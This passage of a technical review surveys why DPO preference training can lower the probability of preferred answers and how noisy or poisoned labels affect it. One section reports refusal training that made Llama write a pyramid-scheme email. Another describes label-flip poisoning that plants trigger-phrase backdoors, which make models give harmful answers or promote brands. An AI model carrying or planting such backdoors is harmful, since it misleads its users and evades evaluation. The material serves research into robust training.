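| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
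| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the table is benign, because Llama-3-8B only switched from "Yes" to "yes", with or without a space in front, which a reader would hardly notice. The harmful cases arose when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings. For example, training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yeah" more likely.

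Each of these numbers is the largest fall between any two steps, so the higher figure may be a peak that the model reached during training. In four of the six rows, the preferred word was still more likely, on average, after 100 steps than at the start. OLMo-1B's shift from "No" to "Yes" was also temporary. It was present after 5 steps, but by step 25 the probability had moved to variants of "no". Displacement could still do harm if a run stopped at the wrong step, but the experiment is better evidence that displacement can become harmful than that it stays harmful.

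The experiment rules out some explanations. Earlier work attributed displacement to too small a model, too many training pairs, answers with many tokens or the SFT stage. But displacement occurred here in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair with single-token answers, and large falls also occurred in models that had skipped SFT. Displacement also occurred with IPO. The falls were often smaller, but Razin and colleagues ran IPO at a tenth of the learning rate, so the difference is weak evidence about which loss is safer.

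### Why similar answers drag each other down

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. It also stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$ it could write next, and scores each token by the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$. The toy model does the same in one dimension, with stored vectors 1, 2 and −1.

Training on a one-token pair moves $h$ towards $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that, among the tokens outside the pair, those that gain most are the ones with the largest inner product

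$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including much of their common meaning, and the resulting vector may point in almost any direction. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. An update in that direction does little to make "No" more likely and may make an unrelated or opposite word much more likely.

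For answers of normal length, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes just before each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is high if the two sums point the same way and the rejected answer's sum has a large magnitude. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

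CHES simplifies the full theoretical result, in which each inner product has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. It sets every coefficient to 1, on the grounds that about 69% of them are positive in practice. The theory also describes only the immediate effect of an update and assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely.

To check that the score still works, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took five subsets of 512 from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each. The higher a subset's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost, while training on the lowest-scoring subset made them more likely. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, predicted almost nothing, although earlier work had linked it to displacement.

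Length may explain part of this success. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer rejected answer raises the score by adding more terms. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected answers. Comparing the score with plain length difference would have shown how much the embeddings add. To filter data, Razin and colleagues switched to a version that divides $H_w$ and $H_l$ by the number of tokens in each answer.

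Training on one preference pair can also affect the answers in other pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on 64 prompts. A single update on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of others with a similar meaning. Once updates from many pairs accumulated, they interfered with related answers elsewhere in the dataset. The paper suggests this interference as a possible cause of displacement.

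### Training a model to refuse made it comply

Beyond one-word replies, whether displacement matters depends on which responses gain the probability, and for most prompts those responses are hard to classify. Responses to unsafe requests are easier to classify because a model either refuses or complies. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often, though both already refused most of them.

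Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. Because the models were already fairly cautious, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

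After one pass of DPO over the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on them fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Llama originally produced two refusals when asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

The data rewarded only refusal, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain this result. It also happened with on-policy data, which people often recommend as a cure for DPO's problems. But for each model, Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began. That rate, 0.000005, is ten times the one Rafailov and colleagues used in their over-optimisation experiments, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

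### Gradient entanglement

Embedding geometry is one of several explanations for displacement. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work directly with gradients, so their account makes no assumptions about the model's internal structure. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and $g_l$ that of the rejected answer's. After a small DPO update on one pair, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

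$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is positive. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and their inner product is 5. The preferred answer then changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The gap grows by $3C$, as it should, although both have fallen. With an inner product of 3, the preferred answer would have risen.

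If the preferred answer has the larger gradient, a big overlap makes both answers more likely instead. This could matter for safety training, where the aim may be to stop the model from writing the rejected answer at all. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was larger, which fits the more common pattern in which both answers become less likely.

The overlap comes mainly from text that the two answers share. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs of answers that differed in one word. With the bare answers "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", it became less likely, and it fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The two answers' gradients opposed each other at the word that differed but almost coincided at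 the shared words, so making the rejected answer less likely also lowered the probability of much of the preferred one.

Yuan and colleagues' proof for one-token answers assumes that training leaves the hidden embeddings fixed, while Razin and colleagues' explanation depends on the embeddings changing. The proof therefore does not contradict the one-word experiments, in which preferred words did become less likely. The gradient formula covers both cases. CHES estimates which pairs are likely to lower the preferred answer's probability, using a single pass through the data and no gradients.

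### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect", in which a strong push against an already unlikely token moves probability to whichever token the model favoured most. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down only the last. Because of the softmax, the update also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 96%, 4% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half its probability, even though the update did not target it.

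They looked for this effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, tracking the log-probability of many kinds of answer during DPO. Preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, as did paraphrases of each, and rejected answers fell faster than preferred ones. Probability shifted to the model's own top choices. At each position in the preferred answer, they recorded the token with the highest probability, and the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model that concentrates this much probability on its top tokens is more likely to repeat itself. Most DPO runs use far fewer than eight passes, so the size of the change is not typical.

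Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole cause. In the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, DPO's upward push on the preferred token always outweighs the squeeze. If the 9% token in the example is the preferred one and gets an equal upward push, it rises to 21%. The objection is correct for that model, but squeezing still explains well what happens to answers that get no upward push of their own. Paraphrases of the preferred answer did fall faster than the preferred answer itself.

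Squeezing should be worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that also process images and reaches a similar conclusion, tracing the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from good ones.

### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe the process as a sequence. The rejected answer's probability drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing rejected answers, and probability disperses to answers outside the data. Their argument rests on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the preferred answer and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

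$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^-}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+}\right| = \frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the preferred answer has a probability of 20% and the rejected one 0.2%, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the preferred answer's. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability, $\pi^-$, approaches zero.

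The formula is correct, but it proves less than it seems to because training adjusts a network's parameters, not the probabilities themselves. DPO's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose derivatives with respect to the two rewards balance, but DPO's derivatives with respect to its implied rewards balance in exactly the same way.

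Their experiments are more persuasive. In a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, the probability of the preferred answers rose at first and then fell over 500 passes, while two answers that appeared in no pair became more likely. The fall was smallest when the model was fairly likely at the start to write both the preferred and the rejected answers.

On mathematics problems, a 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model earned top marks from GPT-4 on 32.2% of its solutions before DPO. This rose to 37.1% after training on pairs the model had written itself, but fell to 28.3% when a different model had written the rejected answers. The 33-billion-parameter version also improved most with its own pairs, from 44.5% to 47.5%, but pairs written entirely by others still raised its score to 46.6%.

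### Is a fall inevitable?

Some of the decline may be an ordinary consequence of moving away from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that it is unavoidable. Averaged over answers that the reference model writes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

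If SFT has taught the reference model to write answers just like the preferred ones, any change from that model's output probabilities will make such answers less likely on average.

Calling the fall in likelihood "unavoidable" is too strong, because preferred answers have won a comparison and are not a random sample of what the reference model writes. In the two-answer example used to compare DPO with IPO, the answer that always won became more likely. But the argument suggests that a modest fall after SFT on the preferred answers is not worrying.

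### Remedies that change the loss

The most direct fix is to add an SFT term, which rewards the model for raising the preferred answer's probability as well as widening the gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

In the gradient example, this amounts to giving $g_w$ more weight. If the weight is 1.5, the preferred answer gains $1.5 \times 4 - 5 = 1$ (in units of $C$) and the rejected one loses $9 - 1.5 \times 5 = 1.5$. If the weight is 2, the preferred answer gains 3 but the rejected one gains 1, so too strong a term makes the rejected answer more likely too.

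DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the correction only when the preferred answer has fallen below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta h - \lambda\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $h$ is still the log-ratio gap. In the earlier example, the preferred answer's log-probability fell from −40 to −42 and the rejected answer's from −30 to −40, which lowers the plain DPO loss. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the same change raises the DPO-Positive loss from 0.693 to 0.798, so training with that loss would discourage it. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries, plain DPO lowered the preferred answer's log-probability, while DPO-Positive and three methods with an SFT term raised it.

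Other methods reduce how strongly training pushes down the rejected answer. MinorDPO, also from 2024, stops pushing that answer down once it is less likely than under the reference model. Yan and colleagues give the two answers separate values of β, keeping the preferred answer's at 0.1 and lowering the other. This helped on a poem-writing task, but lowering the rejected answer's β below about 0.08 brought no consistent gain. Their explanation is that the loss then starts to behave like plain SFT, and the model no longer learns much from comparing the answers.

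Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before applying the usual DPO loss, so that DPO no longer pushes down answers that are already improbable under the model. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one given ordinary SFT, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The judges disagreed more after two passes (65% and 52%), so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

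More recent proposals include changes to the optimiser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions where the loss has high curvature and downward pushes grow fastest, and uses an optimiser that penalises this curvature. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) instead puts DPO inside a two-level optimisation problem.

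### Filtering by CHES, and whether displacement predicts harm

If pairs of similar answers cause the problem, one can remove them. Razin and colleagues returned to the refusal experiment and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers and kept those with one of each. They compared filtering with adding an SFT term, whose strength they tuned for the highest refusal rate. They also compared it with using human-labelled pairs of answers from other models, in which a refusal was always preferred to a compliant answer.

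| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not drop |
| DPO, pairs filtered by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not drop |

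Filtering improved refusals, the purpose of the training, more than the SFT term did. However, the SFT term eliminated the displacement, while filtering barely reduced it in Gemma-2B-IT, and the preferred answers still became much less likely in both models. Filtering probably improved refusals despite this because the filtered pairs contrasted refusing with complying, so the probability that one refusal lost went to other refusals.

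The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, 5% of the roughly 370 training pairs, and each run made a single pass, so the filtered models also had far less training. That could explain why they avoided the collapse, though not why they refused more than before. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

So a falling preferred log-probability is a poor predictor of a worse model, at least in this experiment. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. They leave open whether CHES filtering would help with such training. Two years later, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still used their refusal experiment as its example of practical harm. Displacement is more worrying in mathematics, where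 several groups have found that DPO lowers scores on reasoning tests. Because few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, almost any probability lost by a correct solution will go to a wrong one.

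## How much do wrong or ambiguous preference labels hurt?

The failures described so far can happen even when every label is right, but in practice many labels are wrong or disputable. The harm they do depends on how many there are and whether they follow a pattern, because random errors tend to cancel out, while a model can learn consistent ones.

### Kinds of label noise

The simplest kind of label noise is the random flip, in which every pair has the same chance ε of having its label swapped, as if a labeller occasionally clicked the wrong button. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds its theory on random flips, and most experiments use them because they are easy to control.

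Real labelling mistakes are more common on pairs that are hard to judge. To simulate this, researchers give each answer a true reward and draw the label using the Bradley-Terry formula, so pairs with similar rewards get many wrong labels and pairs with very different rewards get few. Other errors depend on a feature of the answers. For instance, a labeller who likes long answers will mostly mislabel pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

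Two people may want different things from the same prompt, so their labels can disagree without either being wrong. Deliberate corruption differs from both disagreement and accidental error because an attacker can choose which pairs to change and what the model should learn from them.

### How often labellers disagree

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites two often-quoted agreement rates. Researchers and their labellers agreed on about 77% of summary comparisons in one project, and labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on instruction-following in another. The flip rate, meaning the share of labels that are wrong, can be well below the disagreement rate. If two labellers make independent mistakes and disagree 27% of the time, each is wrong on only about 16% of pairs.

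Comparing labels with a more trusted source gives a more direct estimate of how often they are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects such estimates from earlier work. Crowd workers were wrong on 19–37% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and AI judges on 15–34%. Reward models were wrong on 21–27% of Reddit summary pairs.

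Many disagreements between annotators involve ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with hired members of the public on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a tie and the other did not. If annotators had to pick a winner, the dataset would record many of those near-ties as firm preferences.

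People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, the median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, another set of human ratings, the figure was about a third.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagree. The researchers used two datasets with several annotators per pair and ignored cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the most disputed pairs, so it understates the disagreement. The researchers classified samples of these disputes by hand and found that more than 75% involved factors such as length, complexity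 or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

So a high rate of disagreement doesn't mean that the same share of labels needs correcting. But training on one label per pair hides the disagreement, so DPO's ideal gap has no limit. Keeping every vote may not be enough to fix this. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on all the individual annotations, the models still favoured one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

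Some existing labels seem to be plain mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) swapped the labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions, which were 25% of those in Anthropic's dialogue data and 20% of those in the Reddit summaries. DPO then improved more over the SFT model than it had with the original labels, even though some of the swaps may have been wrong.

### Why one wrong pair can outweigh fifty right ones

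DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the reward margin. Suppose a model has learned a general pattern well enough that correctly labelled pairs have a margin of +4. A similar pair with a swapped label then has a margin of −4.

| | Margin | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +4 | 0.018 |
| Swapped label | −4 | 0.982 |

The wrong pair carries about 55 times as much weight as the right one. If 2% of labels were wrong, the wrong pairs would together carry slightly more weight than the other 98%. If 20% were wrong, they would carry nearly 14 times the weight of the right ones. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this weighting aggressive and argue that it amplifies noise.

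But the imbalance limits itself as long as the model treats all the pairs alike. The wrong labels pull the margin down, which raises the weight of the right ones, until the two balance at σ(m) = 1 − ε. With 20% of labels wrong, the margin settles at 1.4. The model is less confident than it would be with clean labels, but it still ranks the answers correctly.

Liang and colleagues prove a general version. If a share $p$ of people truly prefer one answer and labels flip at random at rate ε, the ideal DPO model predicts

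$$p_\varepsilon = p + (1-2p)\,\varepsilon$$

With $p$ = 90% and ε = 20%, the prediction falls to 74%. At β = 0.1, the ideal gap falls from 22 to about 10, which for this pair is much like doubling β. They conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant, which is correct in the sense that the ideal model changes, but random flips never reverse its ranking of the two answers while ε is below 50%.

### How long training memorises errors

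The balance breaks down if the model can tell the mislabelled pairs from the rest. A large network can learn the details of individual prompts, so after enough passes through the data it can fit each wrong label without losing the general pattern. It then prefers the worse answer on those prompts, and perhaps on similar ones, even as its training loss improves.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) reports that deep networks first fit mostly clean examples and later fit mostly mislabelled ones. DPO's weighting should encourage the same order. At first every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the gradient. Once the model has learned the pattern, correctly labelled pairs have almost no weight, and most of the gradient comes from pairs the model still ranks against their labels.

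Some of those pairs are correctly labelled but difficult, and their high loss makes them look just like errors. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a model's predictions must be to the ideal before the DPO loss reliably separates right labels from wrong ones. With 30% of labels flipped and true preferences of 60%, every prediction must be within 4 percentage points of the ideal. A model partway through training is unlikely to be that accurate.

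### Gao, Alon and Metzler's measurements

In April 2024, Gao, Alon and Metzler published an early controlled measurement of what noise costs DPO. They needed labels whose correctness was beyond dispute, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model for each of two tasks, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller SFT model, T5-Large with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They then added noise to the labels in one of three ways:

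- Random noise flipped every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, so near-ties flipped most often.
- Gaussian noise added random errors to the two scores before comparing them, as an imperfect reward model would.

They adjusted each method to reach the same noise rates, from 5% to 50%, and ran DPO at β = 0.5 with 5 to 10 seeds per setting. They then used the true reward model to measure how often the DPO model's answers beat the SFT model's.

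Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise the DPO model still won more than half of its comparisons, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it did worse than the SFT model it started from.

According to the paper's abstract, a 10-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Liang and colleagues repeat this figure without saying that it applies only near the top of the noise range. Most of the measured error rates above lie between 15% and 37%, where the same increase lowers the win rate much less.

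At equal noise rates, random, stochastic and Gaussian noise did similar harm. Stronger regularisation didn't help. Raising β made no difference or made things worse, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly hurt. Discarding pairs with a small difference in reward did help against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it removed over half the data. It could not help against random noise, which affects clear and unclear pairs equally. However, the filter measured those differences with the true reward model, which is not available in practice.

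This design ensures that the zero-noise data contains no wrong labels. But the same reward model defined the correct labels and judged the results, and 770 million parameters is small by current standards, so the shape of the curve is more likely to apply to other models than the exact numbers.

### How much noise learning can survive

Counting labels explains much of that shape. Among 100 labels that bear on the same pattern, the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by 60 on average when 20% are flipped. The lead falls to 20 when 40% are flipped and to 10 at 45%, which is about as much as it varies by chance. The useful signal is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, so the last few percentage points before 50% do the most damage.

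In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) turn this intuition into a theorem that covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. Because practitioners rarely train a language model until the loss stops falling, they study a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

The theorem covers a simpler setting than ordinary text generation. Each prompt belongs to one of two groups, and every prompt has the same two possible single-token answers. One group should get the first answer and the other group the second. The theorem assumes that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one per group. Im and Li checked part of this assumption on Llama-3.1-8B. Its representations varied in length by less than 1%, and those within a group pointed in nearly the same direction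 (average cosine similarity 0.96).

If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, and there are enough pairs, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the model will misrank very few new pairs. The bound on the error shrinks exponentially as the dimension of the representations grows. The guarantee holds up to a noise rate slightly below 50%, and the shortfall is proportional to

$$\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

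where $N$ is the number of pairs and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 makes the shortfall about 2.7 times smaller. Looser clusters make it larger. At exactly 50% noise the model misranks half of new pairs on average, and no amount of data can change that.

As the flip rate $\varepsilon$ rises, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, apart from logarithmic terms. That is about 3 times as many pairs as with clean labels at 20% noise, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that implies the same growth for a loss that corrects for the flip rate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) ran a simulation with 300,000 labels, a third of which differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend was the same as without noise, though the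 fit was slightly looser, and the paper suggests that more data is needed for the trend to become clear when labels are noisy.

Im and Li first tested their theorem on artificial clusters, averaging 100 runs per setting. Accuracy stayed high at greater noise levels when the clusters were tighter or the dataset was larger, and it fell roughly linearly near 50% noise.

They then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic's evaluations, each about one trait. The model's representations separated the two groups well for "willingness to make acausal trades" and poorly for "desire to remove safety precautions". Over ten runs, accuracy held up under much more noise on the well-separated trait. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose representations were further apart, was more robust than the base model on both traits, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was less robust. So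 a flip rate that is harmless to one model can harm another trained on the same data.

These tests resemble classification more than writing. The theorem also covers only how a model ranks two given answers, and earlier sections showed that a model can rank well and still write poor answers.

### Conflicting results on random flips

Later experiments, which used different measures, disagree about how much moderate random noise matters. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) measured how often DPO's step-by-step plans beat those of Google's PaLM 2-L. *TUR-DPO* (2026) measured win rates on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and *Learning Where It Matters* measured preference accuracy on dialogue data.

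| Share of labels flipped at random | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, win rate | not tested | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% | not tested |
| Dialogue, preference accuracy | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Mathematics, win rate | 58.7% | 56.2% | 47.6% | 42.1% | not tested |

As noise rose from 10% to 30%, DPO lost about 3 points on plans and 14 on mathematics. Part of this difference arises because the same change in quality moves a win rate near 80% less than one near 50%. If the win rate on plans had started at 50%, it would have fallen by about 6 points, still less than half the loss on mathematics. The experiments also used different models, data and settings, so they don't show that mathematics itself is more sensitive to noise.

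Errors already present in the labels make the dialogue figures harder to interpret. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) notes that the "noiseless" baseline in its own data may already be very noisy. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% at random raises the true error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. Errors in the test labels also make the measured fall smaller than the real one. If a random 25% of the test labels are wrong, the measured fall of 6.3 points corresponds to a real fall of about 12.6.

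Reward models, which learn from the same kind of labels, also tolerate random noise well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found almost no loss of accuracy until 30–40% of labels were flipped. The models' predicted preferences moved towards 50%, as the formula for the ideal DPO model would suggest, and on UltraFeedback this brought their confidence closer to their real accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a RewardBench score of 0.80 with 25% of labels corrupted, close to the score with clean labels, and 0.76 with 50% corrupted. The corrupted labels were replaced with random ones, which are sometimes right by chance, so these percentages overstate the share of wrong labels.

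### Errors that follow a pattern

*Learning Where It Matters* also tested flips that depended on length and trained the model to prefer shorter answers. Flipping 10% of labels this way lowered DPO's accuracy from 63.3% to 51.7%, barely better than guessing, whereas flipping 10% at random lowered it by one point. At 20%, 30% and 40%, accuracy was 54.3%, 54.3% and 52.0%. The exact size of the first drop is doubtful because, oddly, 10% noise did more harm than 20%. But at every noise rate, accuracy was lower than with random flips.

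This seems to contradict Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found that the kind of noise hardly mattered. But none of their three kinds favoured a particular feature of the answers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains why that matters, using a simplified model in which an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features. If flips are independent of the features, and the features follow a bell curve, DPO still learns the right relative weights and gets only the strength of the preferences wrong. Flips that depend on length change the relative weights, and more data with the same bias doesn't correct them.

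### Deliberate corruption

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can produce the most consistent pattern of errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simple model in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a label reverses the direction of a pair's push and changes its weight from σ(−m) to σ(m). These two weights add up to 1, so a flip changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. Random flips mostly push against the general pattern, which the correct majority reinforces, but an attacker can choose flips that all push in some other direction, where few correct labels oppose them.

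That helps to explain why corrupting very few pairs can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, studied three models with about 7 billion parameters. When the attacker knew the model and chose the pairs well, corrupting about 0.5% of them (roughly 212 of 42,537) made the model give harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Pairs chosen at random had to make up 4–5% of the data to have much effect. Changing the model's behaviour without a trigger required corrupting tens of per cent of the pairs. The effect grew with more passes through the data and with a lower β, which fits the account of memorisation above.

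The harm from poisoned preference pairs varies greatly between models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered 3–5% of the pairs used to train 22 models, mostly with DPO. One test tried to make models mention a particular brand or political topic when a trigger was present. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to about 82, and larger models were not reliably safer. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger, so an ordinary evaluation would probably miss the change. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found a smaller effect when 10% of 2,000 pairs were corrupt. DPO shifted some of the model's answers on the targeted questions but left its general knowledge score intact.

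A small percentage of a very large dataset is still many pairs, so it matters whether an attack depends on the share of altered pairs or on their number. In pretraining, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. In preference training, Fu and colleagues found that the effect increased with the share of altered pairs, but they did not separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

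## Do losses designed for noisy labels work?

DPO gives the most gradient weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, which include many mislabelled pairs. Several modified losses are designed to limit the damage from mislabelling. Some need an estimate of the flip rate, while others use the model's predictions to weight each label.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, suggested conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It borrows label smoothing from ordinary classification and treats every label as wrong with probability ε. With $m$ as the reward margin, the loss is

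$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss has the same form as the average DPO loss on a pair where a share 1 − ε of people agree with the label. It is lowest at $m = \log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 2.2 at ε = 0.1 and 1.4 at ε = 0.2. If a pair's margin goes past that point, the gradient pulls it back. So, unlike plain DPO, cDPO has a finite target margin even when each pair has only one label.

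However, cDPO does not undo the effect of wrong labels. In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer answer A, but with 20% random flips DPO learns a preference of 74%. With ε = 0.2, cDPO smooths the labels a second time and learns 64%, further from the true 90%. Chowdhury and colleagues object to this bias. cDPO's gradient weight is DPO's weight minus ε, so a swapped pair with a margin of −4 still has a weight of 0.78, compared with 0.98 under DPO.

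### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. Where cDPO adds the loss for the opposite label, rDPO subtracts it. Writing $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss,

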